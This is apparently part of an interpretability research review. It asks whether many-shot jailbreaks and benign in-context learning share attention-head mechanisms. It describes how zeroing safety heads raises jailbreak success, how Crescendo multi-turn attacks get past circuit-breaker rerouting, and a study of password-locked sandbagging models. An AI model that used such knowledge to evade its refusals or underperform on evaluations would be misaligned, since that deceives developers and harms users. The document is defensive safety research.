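The ablation results were uneven. Masking eight vulnerability heads improved Llama-3.2-3B's performance on prompts with a wrong example by 11.1%, and masking five susceptible heads improved Qwen3-0.6B's by 10.3%. In Qwen3-4B, neither kind of ablation improved performance by more than 2%, and masking five vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B had no effect. Masking random heads reduced performance slightly in every model, so the selected heads seem to matter, but they did not cause most of the errors in any model.

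In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same for the sums and the invented words, but only four of the top 20 vulnerability heads were. Jiao and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign that the early stage is more task-specific. But by the calculation above, four shared heads is still about ten times as many as expected by chance if any head could be chosen. Even if all the vulnerability heads came from the same ten layers, that many would be shared by chance only about 3% of the time, so the early stage probably has some general components too.

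The two kinds of head also seem to be connected. When the researchers masked the vulnerability heads in Qwen3-4B, the wrong example influenced the susceptible heads less, and the drop was larger than when they masked random heads. The researchers describe this as a case study, but it is an example of heads on different lists that work in sequence, even though comparing the lists alone would have classed them as separate mechanisms.

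This arrangement resembles *shared reading, separate refusal decision*, but the late heads here selected between two arithmetic rules, and the prompts contained nothing to refuse. Safety heads might act at the same late stage or through a separate route.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied refusal directly. They started from the idea that pretraining gives a language model a strong tendency to continue whatever text it is given, and that safety training has to work against this tendency. Using a jailbreak that exploits the tendency, they looked for the attention heads that promote continuation and those that promote refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts contained no demonstrations.

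For each head, they compared a run in which the model refused with one in which the jailbreak succeeded, and used a form of activation patching to estimate how much the head contributed to the difference. As written, their formula for this score would be highest for a head that had no effect. That may be a mistake in the description, but it makes the next step more important. They zeroed each of the ten highest-ranked heads in turn. If the jailbreak then succeeded more often, they called the head a safety head, and if less often, a continuation head.

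The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak succeeded in Llama-2-7B-Chat with one to three heads of each kind zeroed.

| Test set | Heads zeroed | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | Safety | 58% | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| | Continuation | 58% | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| | Random | 58% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| AdvBench | Safety | 16.0% | 20.8% | 27.1% | 34.0% |
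| | Continuation | 16.0% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| | Random | 16.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% |

Making the heads' outputs five times larger had the opposite effects. On MaliciousInstruct, strengthening three safety heads cut the success rate from 58% to 16%, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 92%.

A few heads can shift the balance either way, while random heads have almost no effect. But those few heads account for only part of the jailbreak. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every request in MaliciousInstruct without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak added all 58 points of its success rate. Zeroing three continuation heads removed only 14 of those points, almost all of them from the first head.

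Deng and colleagues also sorted the heads by their effect on the success rate in the same test sets that they later used to confirm the heads' roles. Zeroing three random heads didn't have these effects, but that control can't show how well the labels would apply to new requests. The success rate depends on matching phrases in the first 32 tokens of each response, so it indicates only whether the model started to comply.

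The lack of overlap between the two kinds of head isn't evidence that following examples and refusing run on separate mechanisms. The sorting rule guarantees it, because zeroing a head can't both raise and lower the success rate, so the lists would be disjoint even if every head belonged to one tightly connected circuit. The result also isn't a double dissociation, since both interventions change the same behaviour in opposite directions. To show one, the researchers would have had to measure a second ability under these ablations, such as learning a translation task from examples, and they didn't.

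Deng and colleagues don't compare their continuation heads with induction or function-vector heads. That comparison would be particularly useful because the tendency to continue a text and the tendency to follow examples in it are plausibly related. *Shared machinery* would predict a large overlap between continuation heads and the other two kinds.

### Safety heads do different jobs in different models

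Deng and colleagues also asked what their safety heads contribute. They adapted Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which a judgment of harm favours the answer "Yes" and a tendency to refuse favours "No".

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests the model identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, and making the heads' outputs five times larger raised it to 96.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the safety heads left the share unchanged at 97.1%, but making their outputs five times larger reduced it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that Llama's safety heads mainly recognise harm and Qwen's mainly carry out refusals.

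The evidence is stronger for Llama, because removing the heads and amplifying them both changed its judgments in the expected direction. Qwen's heads affected its answers only when amplified several times over, which could have disrupted the model more generally.

If the distinction is right, the term "safety head" covers two stages that the candidate answers treat separately. A head that recognises harm reads the request and might plausibly read demonstrations too. A head that carries out refusal acts on what other heads have read. An overlap between safety heads and function-vector heads in Llama would then suggest that the same heads read both requests and demonstrations, while the same overlap in Qwen would be closer to evidence that following examples and refusing are one process.

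Different studies also identify different safety heads. In Llama 2 7B, He and colleagues singled out one head that signals refusal and one that signals agreement. Neither matches the example heads that Deng and colleagues name, even if one study numbers layers and heads from zero and the other from one. He and colleagues found their two heads at the same positions in Vicuna 7B, which shares Llama 2's base model, and they found another such match between the 13-billion-parameter versions. Similar results from Llama 2 and Vicuna should therefore not count as independent findings.

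Zhou and colleagues gave a model a long system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it to be harmless, then ablated a safety head and made harmful requests. In the examples they selected, the model neither refused nor answered, and instead repeated part of the system prompt. Perhaps the head normally helps the model apply instructions from its context, and so does some of the same work as heads that read demonstrations. A few selected examples can't establish that, because the ablation may simply have disrupted the model's processing more generally.

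### Ablations that reduce compliance

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) contains the experiment closest to the missing comparison. The researchers gave models harmful requests inside a wrapper, which is surrounding text that may persuade the model to comply. Ablating the top-ranked attention heads reduced compliance and mostly preserved the models' behaviour on benign instructions. Weakening or strengthening the same heads had small, inconsistent effects.

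They also measured how much attention the models paid to the wrapper. Harmful wrappers consistently drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. So the amount of attention did not determine the outcome. Either the heads extracted different information from the wrapper, or later components used the same information differently.

These results make it more plausible that some heads help jailbreaks much more than they help ordinary requests. But following a benign instruction is different from learning a task from examples, so the ablation could have destroyed the model's ability to learn from examples without affecting how it follows instructions. The wrappers were also not sets of harmful demonstrations.

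## Does rerouting harmful representations leave in-context learning intact?

Ablation switches off parts of a finished model, but researchers can also try to separate harmful behaviour from benign behaviour by retraining the model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this by changing the model's internal states. They argued that ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but that any attack that gets past the refusal can still reach the states that produce harmful answers. Their method, representation rerouting, alters those states so that the model can't continue a harmful answer even after it has started one. They call the mechanism that interrupts the answer a circuit breaker.

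### How rerouting works

The training uses a harmful set and a retain set. The harmful set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that does not refuse. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary instructional conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Llama 3 8B already refused most harmful requests, so a harmful request would often have produced the internal states behind a refusal rather than a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing normally.

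1. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and gave a second copy small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. Training changes only the adapters.
2. They ran each harmful text through both copies and compared the two internal states at layers 10 and 20. The rerouting loss is high if the states point the same way.
3. They ran each retained text through both copies too. The retain loss is high if the states differ at all.
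4. They adjusted the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

If h is the frozen model's state and h′ the state of the model in training, then

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

total loss at step t of T = α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

Suppose the frozen model's state on a harmful sentence is (3, 4). The rerouting loss is 1 if the new state is also (3, 4), and 0 if the new state is (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original. A new state of (−3, −4) has a cosine of −1, but the loss is still 0, so the loss does not push the state past the right angle. The constant α was 10 for Llama 3, so the rerouting loss started with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0, and both ended with a weight of 5.

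The rerouting loss specifies only where a harmful state must not be, so it does not train the model to refuse. Under attack, a rerouted model typically starts a harmful answer and then breaks down into meaningless text. Training took only 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

### The results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in ten settings. One setting used plain harmful requests, and the other nine used different attacks, including prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer.

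| | Mistral 7B: before / after | Llama 3 8B: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, average of ten settings | 76.7% / 9.8% | 38.1% / 3.8% |
| Harmful answers, prefilling | 95.0% / 4.9% | 84.9% / 3.3% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.60 / 7.53 | 8.05 / 8.00 |
| Six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4% / 65.4% | 68.8% / 68.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% / 3.4% | 2.2% / 6.2% |

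A version of Mistral trained against one specific attack did much worse than the rerouted model. It still gave harmful answers 31.7% of the time, and its MT-Bench score fell to 6.00. That contrast explains much of the interest in rerouting, which used no examples of the attacks and reduced general ability only slightly. Rerouting nearly tripled Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests, but they stayed far below the 20.6% that Zou and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Opus.

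Protection also depended on which harms the model was trained to resist. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on one category of harm each. The models resisted requests from that category well, but their resistance to other categories depended on how similar those were to the training category. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and none of their tests used hundreds of harmful demonstrations. Researchers have since bypassed the protection in several ways, including with multi-turn conversations and inputs optimised against the model's internal states.

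### What does rerouting separate?

These results suggest, but don't establish, that harmful and benign in-context learning are separable. Training shifted the harmful states while the harmless ones stayed nearly fixed, so the two may differ inside the model. If the two kinds of learning are separable, a developer could presumably block one and keep the other.

The results support separability by training, at least for the kinds of text that Zou and colleagues tested. But the losses sort text by its content, so the results don't show whether different mechanisms read harmful and benign demonstrations. Suppose one attention head reads every demonstration by picking out the first number in its state. If a translation pair has the state (4, 2) and a harmful exchange has the state (5, 1), the head passes on 4 and 5. Rerouting then turns (5, 1) into the orthogonal vector (−1, 5) and leaves (4,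 2) alone, so the head passes on 4 and −1. Harmful demonstrations have lost their effect and translation works as before, although the same unchanged head reads both.

In a real many-shot prompt, rerouting could act while the model reads the demonstrations or while it writes the answer. Zou and colleagues gave a rerouted Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared its internal states with those of the original model. From layer 10 onwards, the states diverged while the model was still reading the text. Harmful demonstrations might therefore lose their content before the heads in later layers can use it. Alternatively, the demonstrations might have their full effect and lead the model to comply, after which the adapters garble the answer. Both would look like a successful defence, and both could happen even if harmful and benign demonstrations used the same mechanism.

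Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the original model's activations, using the same harmful and retain sets, and stopped the answer as soon as it flagged a token. Across five settings, this cut harmful answers from an average of 32.6% to 6.8% in Llama 3, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. In Mistral, it cut them from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. The attackers in this test did not know about the classifier, so the comparison favours it. Still, the classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so the model learns from examples exactly as it did before. Its success shows that harmful text produces recognisable states, and rerouting requires little more than such states to work.

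Rerouting would probably work on a harmless contrast too. If a developer put French text in the "harmful" set and German text in the retain set, training could presumably degrade the model's French while preserving its German. This result would be weak evidence that the model uses different heads to learn from French and German examples.

### What happens as a conversation grows?

Even the separation of content is less complete than the 2024 figures suggest. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the rerouted Llama 3 8B against Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocuous questions and approaches a harmful subject over several turns. Across ten harmful goals, with about 20 automated attempts at each, the attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against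 the rerouted one. Rerouting reduced success from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal, but on six of the ten it reduced success by less than 10 points or not at all.

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations that they had conducted by hand. They kept the final harmful answer word for word the same and varied only how much of the preceding conversation the model saw. Then they measured how the model represented the words of that answer:

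1. They trained a classifier on the model's states to distinguish the harmful set from the retain set. On new single-turn examples, it was 99.9% accurate for the rerouted model and 99.7% accurate for the original.
2. They gave the model the last exchange alone, then the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation.
3. At each length, they counted how many tokens of the final answer the classifier labelled harmful.

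The share of harmful tokens tended to fall as the conversation grew longer, usually dropping sharply when the model saw two exchanges instead of one. When the model saw the full conversation, the answer's states lay closer to the retain set than to the harmful set. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, far more of the same tokens counted as harmful. This pattern appeared in both the original and the rerouted model.

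The circuit breaker is vulnerable to gradual conversations because its adapters were trained to redirect one region of states and leave another alone. A token's state depends on everything before it as well as on the token itself, so the states of a harmful answer at the end of such a conversation fall largely in the region that training protected. The adapters are therefore unlikely to redirect them.

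Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested which parts of the conversation matter. They put the whole exchange into a single user message, without the markers that attribute earlier answers to the assistant, and got nearly identical results. When they blocked attention to the model's earlier answers, more tokens counted as harmful in some conversations, but little changed in others, where the user's own questions probably had more influence. The context that the turns supply therefore matters more than the number of turns.

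Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one kind of attack and that the classifier may respond to some other difference between short exchanges and long conversations. A harmful answer after a long, unrelated conversation would be a useful control.

It is unclear whether many-shot jailbreaks exploit the same gap. Like Crescendo, they lengthen the context, and Chen and colleagues found that a query's state drifts towards the harmless region as harmful demonstrations accumulate. But every harmful demonstration contains openly harmful content, unlike Crescendo's turns, so the demonstrations could set off the circuit breaker that Crescendo avoids. Success with one attack against a rerouted model therefore does not predict success with the other.

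### A block on top of an intact ability

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) examines what remains in a model after rerouting. It studies sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. To create a controlled case, Le and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then applied rerouting to the states that the model produced without the password.

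With the password, the model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its original ceiling. When Le and colleagues removed the rerouting adapter, the model returned to the ordinary password lock, which their other methods could open. They describe the ability as "gated, not destroyed".

The gate was hard to open while the adapter was in place. Their main method, grafting, takes the direction v that separates the model's locked and unlocked states and sets the state's coordinate along it to the unlocked value t:

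h → h − (h·v)v + t·v

On the plain password lock, grafting recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. On the rerouted model it recovered −11%, meaning accuracy got slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. A more elaborate map reproduced the unlocked states closely, with an error of only 0.01 along the direction the lock depends on, but still recovered almost nothing. Le and colleagues explain that the adapter acts again on every pass through the model, so later layers undo a fixed correction made earlier. They tested only fixed corrections and note that stronger attacks, tailored to each input, do break circuit breakers.

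Measuring only a model's preferred answer letter can overstate how much accuracy grafting restores. On a model released by another team, Le and colleagues found that grafting restored 89% of the lost accuracy by this measure. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the coherent recovery was only 35%.

The experiment is an analogy, because the locked ability was answering multiple-choice questions, not learning from harmful demonstrations. It does suggest that whatever mechanism harmful demonstrations use may survive rerouting intact, with the adapter blocking its effect. The password also illustrates the objection to the tempting inference. The model was blocked from answering a question without the password but not with it, so rerouting can separate two contexts that draw on the same knowledge.

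### Which result would bear on the question?

Researchers would need to measure harmful and benign in-context learning in the same model, before and after rerouting. For harmful demonstrations, they could track how compliance changes from a few examples to several hundred, as Ackerman and Panickssery did for fine-tuned models. For benign demonstrations, they would need to measure how much the examples raise accuracy on tasks the model can't do without them.

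If rerouting weakened both harmful and benign in-context learning but left the model's other abilities intact, that would suggest the two share parts. If it weakened only harmful in-context learning, the result would be ambiguous, because rerouting might have blocked the model's access to harmful content rather than a separate learning mechanism. A harmless task that uses harmful text could help separate these explanations. For instance, a model could learn from examples to give hateful comments one arbitrary label and inoffensive comments another. If a rerouted model failed at this but still learned to label film reviews in the same way, it would have lost access to the harmful content, regardless of the examples' purpose.

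No published study appears to report both measurements for a rerouted model. The benchmarks that Zou and colleagues used are weak evidence about benign in-context learning. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, a public ranking based on the same six tests, normally includes examples in its prompts: 25 for ARC (school science questions), 10 for HellaSwag (common sense), and 5 for three of the others. Zou and colleagues don't state how many they used. If they followed the same practice, the scores suggest that rerouted models can still handle prompts with a few examples. ARC changed by less than a point in both models, while HellaSwag had the largest drop in each, 1.8 points in Llama 3 and 2.2 in Mistral. But without scores for prompts that contain no examples, we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from in-context learning.

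There is also a theoretical reason not to assume that the retain set protects this ability. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, in simplified transformers with linear attention, training all the attention weights on a task without examples can substantially reduce performance with examples. The damage is smaller if training changes only the value matrix, which determines what information a head moves, and not the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the head attends to. Rerouting puts adapters in all the linear layers up to layer 20, and its retain set consists mainly of ordinary conversations. The damage may not occur, however, because the retain loss is stricter than the training in that analysis and holds internal states fixed as well as answers. Adding prompts with examples to the retain set would be a sensible precaution, although the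 analysis finds that training with examples of one task can reduce few-shot performance on others.

Researchers have made each measurement separately for other kinds of safety training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares accuracy with no examples and with five on six common-sense tests, after applying methods that restore a model's safety. On five of the six tests, Llama 2 7B gained more from the examples after the paper's own method than after any other. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it gained 1.3 points, while after the other methods it gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. Safety methods can therefore differ in how much they preserve in-context learning, though gains this small make damage hard to detect.

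Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest test with harmful demonstrations in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their method disturbs the model's internal states in whatever way makes a harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse despite the disturbance. They tested it on many-shot jailbreaks combined with an optimised string of text. In Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate was 16.5% before training, 3.3% after refusal training alone and 0% after the full method. General knowledge scores on MMLU were 63.8%, 63.9% and 61.3% respectively. They did not measure how much examples improved the model's performance, so the small fall in MMLU could reflect lost knowledge, weaker learning from examples or neither.

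## Which experiments could tell shared from separate mechanisms?

Chen and colleagues say the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking is unexplained, and no published study appears to have run the two interventions that would distinguish the three candidate answers. Researchers already have the tools, but the hard part is choosing prompts, controls and measurements that leave only one explanation for the result.

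### Matching the demonstrations

The comparison needs three sets of demonstrations. The first is harmful, and the second pairs harmless rewrites of the same requests with helpful answers. Dai and Patel made such rewrites by having a language model turn 1,492 harmful requests into safe ones with the same general sentence structure, so a question about breaking into a car might become one about cleaning a car. The third set teaches an ordinary task that the model can't do without examples.

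The third set is the hardest to match because most benign tasks in the literature have one-word answers, and that difference in format could be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. A researcher could instead use harmless conversations with an arbitrary rule, such as starting each answer with "dax" if the request concerns a person and "wug" if it concerns an object. Without examples, the model could only guess which word to use.

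All three sets should have the same chat layout, number of demonstrations and length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that length was the main factor in whether many-shot attacks succeeded, so the rewrites are a better baseline than a prompt without demonstrations. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to at most 2,000 characters, or 1,500 for the rewrites, which makes the sets similar in length on average. Matching each harmful demonstration with a rewrite of the same number of tokens would be stricter.

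The researcher then measures two effects:

jailbreak effect = compliance with new harmful requests after harmful demonstrations − compliance after the rewrites

learning effect = label accuracy after the ordinary-task examples − accuracy after the same examples with shuffled labels

### Ranking and ablating the heads

The function-vector score extends naturally to harmful demonstrations. To score a head a for the jailbreak, the researcher runs the model on the rewrites, replaces the head's output with its average over harmful contexts, and measures how far the model moves towards compliance:

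jailbreak score of a = log-odds(comply | rewrites, a replaced) − log-odds(comply | rewrites)

The task score uses the same calculation, with shuffled labels instead of the rewrites and the correct label instead of compliance. The heads that score highest on each measure form a jailbreak list and a task list.

The requests used to rank the heads shouldn't also be used to test them, because a head that seems responsible for the jailbreak on 50 requests might do nothing specific on the next 50. Yin and Steinhardt kept their scoring and test tasks separate for the same reason. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this can happen. It searched for groups of attention heads whose removal made a model's storytelling resemble a particular type of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Removing these groups also damaged language on other prompts,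 but the two targeted types of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers to those prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion, which spares the top heads of the other kind, needs a small change here. If both behaviours depend on the same heads to read demonstrations, those heads will be on both the task list and the jailbreak list, and if each experiment spares the other list's heads, neither will ablate them. One experiment should therefore ablate the whole task list, and the other should ablate only the jailbreak heads that are not on the task list. Each ablation also needs a control that removes the same number of random heads from the same layers.

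### Three possible results

Suppose the intact model labels 90% of inputs correctly after proper examples and 50% after shuffled ones, a learning effect of 40 points. Suppose it also complies with 60% of harmful requests after harmful demonstrations and 10% after the rewrites, a jailbreak effect of 50 points. The table gives invented values for both effects after each ablation, with the learning effect first.

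| Result | Whole task list ablated | Jailbreak-only heads ablated | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation | 5 / 46 | 38 / 6 | Separate refusal suppression |
| Single dissociation | 5 / 8 | 38 / 6 | Shared reading, separate refusal decision |
| Shared mechanism | 5 / 8 | 22 / 27 | Shared machinery |

*Separate refusal suppression* predicts the outcome in the first row. Harmful demonstrations still make a model comply when it can no longer learn the labels, and a model can still learn the labels when harmful demonstrations no longer make it comply.

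In the second row, ablating the task heads ends both behaviours, but ablating the jailbreak-only heads ends only the jailbreak. We would expect this if both behaviours depend on the same reading heads and only the jailbreak depends on a later refusal stage.

In the third row, ablating the jailbreak-only heads reduces both effects by a little under half, so these heads are not specific to the jailbreak and look like minor parts of a shared mechanism.

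Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a double dissociation of this kind between two ways of copying from a prompt. They ranked attention heads separately by how much each helped a model copy the next random token and how much it helped copy a whole word made of several tokens. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the whole-word heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense. Ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left it able to do the other tasks. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but the effect of ablating token heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The separation was also weaker when every word was a single token, so its size depends partly on the choice of tasks.

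Feucht and colleagues showed that ablation can separate two mechanisms that both learn from the prompt, though they did not study refusal. But a double dissociation is evidence only about the heads tested, since both behaviours might depend on an earlier head that neither list includes.

### Difficulty can look like separation

A single mechanism with no separate refusal stage could also produce the single dissociation in the second row. Suppose one signal of strength 10 carries the influence of all demonstrations. The jailbreak needs at least 7, perhaps because it has to overcome trained refusals, while the label rule needs only 5. Ablating the jailbreak-only heads leaves 6, which is enough for the labels but not for the jailbreak. Ablating the task heads leaves 2, and both fail.

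One remedy is to include harder benign tasks, such as a rule with six labels or one with an exception. The researcher first scales down the outputs of the task heads in steps, to 90%, 80% and so on, and notes when each behaviour fails. If the jailbreak fails below 70% and the harder rule below 80%, the harder rule is more fragile. The researcher then ablates the jailbreak-only heads. If all the behaviours depend on one signal, the harder rule should fail along with the jailbreak. If the harder rule survives, the difference in difficulty can't explain the result.

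### Copying states between contexts

Ablation identifies which heads matter, but not what information they carry. To find that out, researchers can patch activations between a harmful context and its rewritten version. Both prompts end with the same request, so their final tokens line up.

Researchers should patch in both directions. Copying a head's output from the harmful context into the harmless one tests whether that output is sufficient to produce compliance, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these tests are not symmetric. Suppose either of two heads can weaken refusal enough for the model to comply. Copying one head's output from the harmful context into the harmless one will then produce compliance, but copying one head's output in the opposite direction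 will change nothing because the other head is still active. If the model complies only when both heads act, the results are reversed. Patching in only one direction could therefore miss both heads.

The two contexts also need to differ in the assistant's conduct and as little else as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching finds the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Harmful demonstrations differ from their rewrites in subject matter as well as in the assistant's conduct, so a head that only tracks dangerous topics could seem to matter. It would help to add a set that pairs the same harmful requests with refusals as long as the harmful answers. A head that responds to the difference between the harmful demonstrations and this set is responding to what the assistant does.

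The same method can reset the refusal decision. The researcher takes the residual stream at the template tokens after the request in the harmless context, copies it into the harmful context, and checks whether refusal returns. Checking whether benign learning survives takes more care, because the patch replaces the whole state, including what the model has learned about labels. Both contexts have to teach the "dax" and "wug" rule. Otherwise, the patch would erase the rule under any of the three answers. Even then, if the rule seems to survive, the model may be using the copy that came with the patch. A narrower patch would change only the state's component along the refusal direction.

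If refusal returns and the labels survive the narrow patch, that counts against *shared machinery*. Path patching, a variant that changes only what one component receives from another, can help distinguish the other two answers by testing where the refusal stage gets its information. Under *shared reading, separate refusal decision*, task heads send information about the demonstrations, directly or indirectly, to the components that determine whether the model refuses, so blocking those paths should restore refusal without affecting the labels. Under *separate refusal suppression*, blocking them should have little effect.

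### Heads that take over after ablation

A model can compensate for an ablation while it is running. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the contribution of one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts, and a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and might have been expected to teach it such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that models recover about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 5 points to a token's score would lower the score by only 1.5.

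If later heads compensated for the ablated task heads, the model might keep learning labels and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the task heads don't matter. To check for this, the researcher can record what later heads contribute before and after the ablation. If some contribute more afterwards, the researcher can hold their outputs at the original values or ablate them too. Patching head outputs from the harmful context into the harmless one can also reveal a head that is sufficient even when others can replace it.

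A whole mechanism can also have a backup. In the experiment by Feucht and colleagues, either route could copy ordinary English words, and copying survived when either one was ablated. Harmful demonstrations might similarly weaken refusal both by setting a pattern to follow and by suppressing refusal directly. The jailbreak would then survive the loss of either mechanism, and only removing both would stop it.

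### What should replace a head's output?

Setting a head's output to zero is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a model and may give later layers an input they never normally receive. Replacing the output with its average avoids much of that problem. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), averaging deletes only information that varies across the chosen prompts.

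The result of an ablation depends on which prompts supply the replacement value. Suppose a head writes 5 along some direction when the demonstrations are harmful and 1 when they are benign rewrites. Averaging over harmful contexts only gives a replacement of 5, so ablating the head on a harmful prompt changes nothing. The head would then appear irrelevant, even though its output differs between harmful and benign demonstrations. Averaging over equal numbers of both contexts gives 3, which removes half of the difference. Copying the output from the matching rewrite gives 1, which removes all of it.

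*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that conclusions can change with how the prompt is corrupted and how success is measured. The best way to guard against this is to repeat the main experiment with several kinds of replacement values. Yin and Steinhardt tried zeros and outputs from randomly chosen heads, and their conclusions held.

### Scores that can't move, or that move together

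Ablation can show which heads support a jailbreak only if the demonstrations measurably jailbreak the model. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refused most harmful requests whatever its prompt contained, so ablating any of its heads might seem to spare or abolish the jailbreak, depending on noise. Models that comply with nearly everything are also a poor choice, because demonstrations can barely raise their compliance. Researchers should choose models and numbers of demonstrations that keep both the jailbreak effect and the benign in-context learning effect well away from their minimum and maximum, and report the size of both effects before any ablation.

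In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) set out to test whether comprehension and production of text can dissociate in small language models, as reading and writing can after brain damage. Every model scored 100% for comprehension on one group of test items and 0% for production on another. Those scores alone determined the table that was supposed to test for a dissociation, so he withdrew the result.

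His second problem was that some ablations damage a model far more than others. In GPT-2, the worst damage to production was more than a hundred times the median. He tried three indices of selective damage, and all of them mainly measured how badly the ablation had broken the model. In the jailbreak comparison, the researcher should therefore report the two effects separately and compare ablations that do similar damage to ordinary text. Testing a few groups of heads chosen in advance also helps. When Saldaña Ulloa compared damage by rank rather than with an index, he tested hundreds of components, so many that none could stand out from chance.

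His third problem was that both scores contained the probability of the same target word. Changes in that probability explained 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to comprehension, so the two kinds of damage seemed linked. The jailbreak comparison could fail in the same way if the researcher counted a refusal as a wrong label. An ablation that made the model refuse everything would then lower both the jailbreak effect and the learning effect, which would look like evidence for a shared mechanism. Comparing only the probabilities of "dax" and "wug" avoids this.

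### Judging the answers

A judge that sorts answers only into refusals and compliance, like the one Dai and Patel used, counts vague, harmless answers as compliance. It would probably also count the garbled text that some ablations produce as compliance, so an ablation that broke the model could look like one that stopped it from refusing.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* gives broken output its own category, based on 259 examples, to distinguish recovery from a different kind of failure. For most heads in a damaging group, restoring that head alone stopped the output from resembling the targeted disorder. But 80% of the resulting answers were broken in another way, and only 13% resembled normal speech. Removing random directions from the model's states also produced an apparent recovery in 50 or 51 of 54 cases. Similarly, a patch that lowers harmful compliance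 has restored refusal only if the model now refuses in coherent text.

The comparison therefore needs to distinguish at least refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and broken text. People should check a sample from every condition, because automatic judges make mistakes. In the aphasia study, experts considered 77 steered answers broken. The classifier agreed on only 51 of them, and a language-model judge agreed on 23.

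### Small models and large ones

Most of the evidence comes from models small enough to run on a university's computers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters, and the largest models in the copying experiment had 8 billion. Model size affected both the importance of function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's tests and the number of heads needed to undo refusal in Yin, Han and Li's, so results from small models on either question may not hold for larger ones.

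Researchers could test whether a result depends on model size by repeating the whole comparison, including the ranking, at several sizes within one family of models. A separation that grows steadily from 1 to 70 billion parameters would be a better guide to larger models than a clear result at one size. Outside researchers can't patch the activations of closed commercial models, so only the developers could check whether the pattern holds in those models.

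### Does training create the separation?

A difference between the two mechanisms could come from pretraining or from later safety training. Researchers can find out which by running the same comparison on successive checkpoints of one model: the base model, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and the final release. Dai and Patel compared the last three checkpoints for OLMo, but looked only at outputs. They found that harmless demonstrations stopped raising harmful compliance after preference optimisation, and suggested extending the analysis to base models.

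If ablation gives the shared pattern after supervised fine-tuning but a double dissociation after preference optimisation, then preference optimisation probably created the separation. If the double dissociation is already present after supervised fine-tuning, the change in OLMo's behaviour needs another explanation, perhaps that preference optimisation only changed how strongly the model responds to each kind of demonstration.

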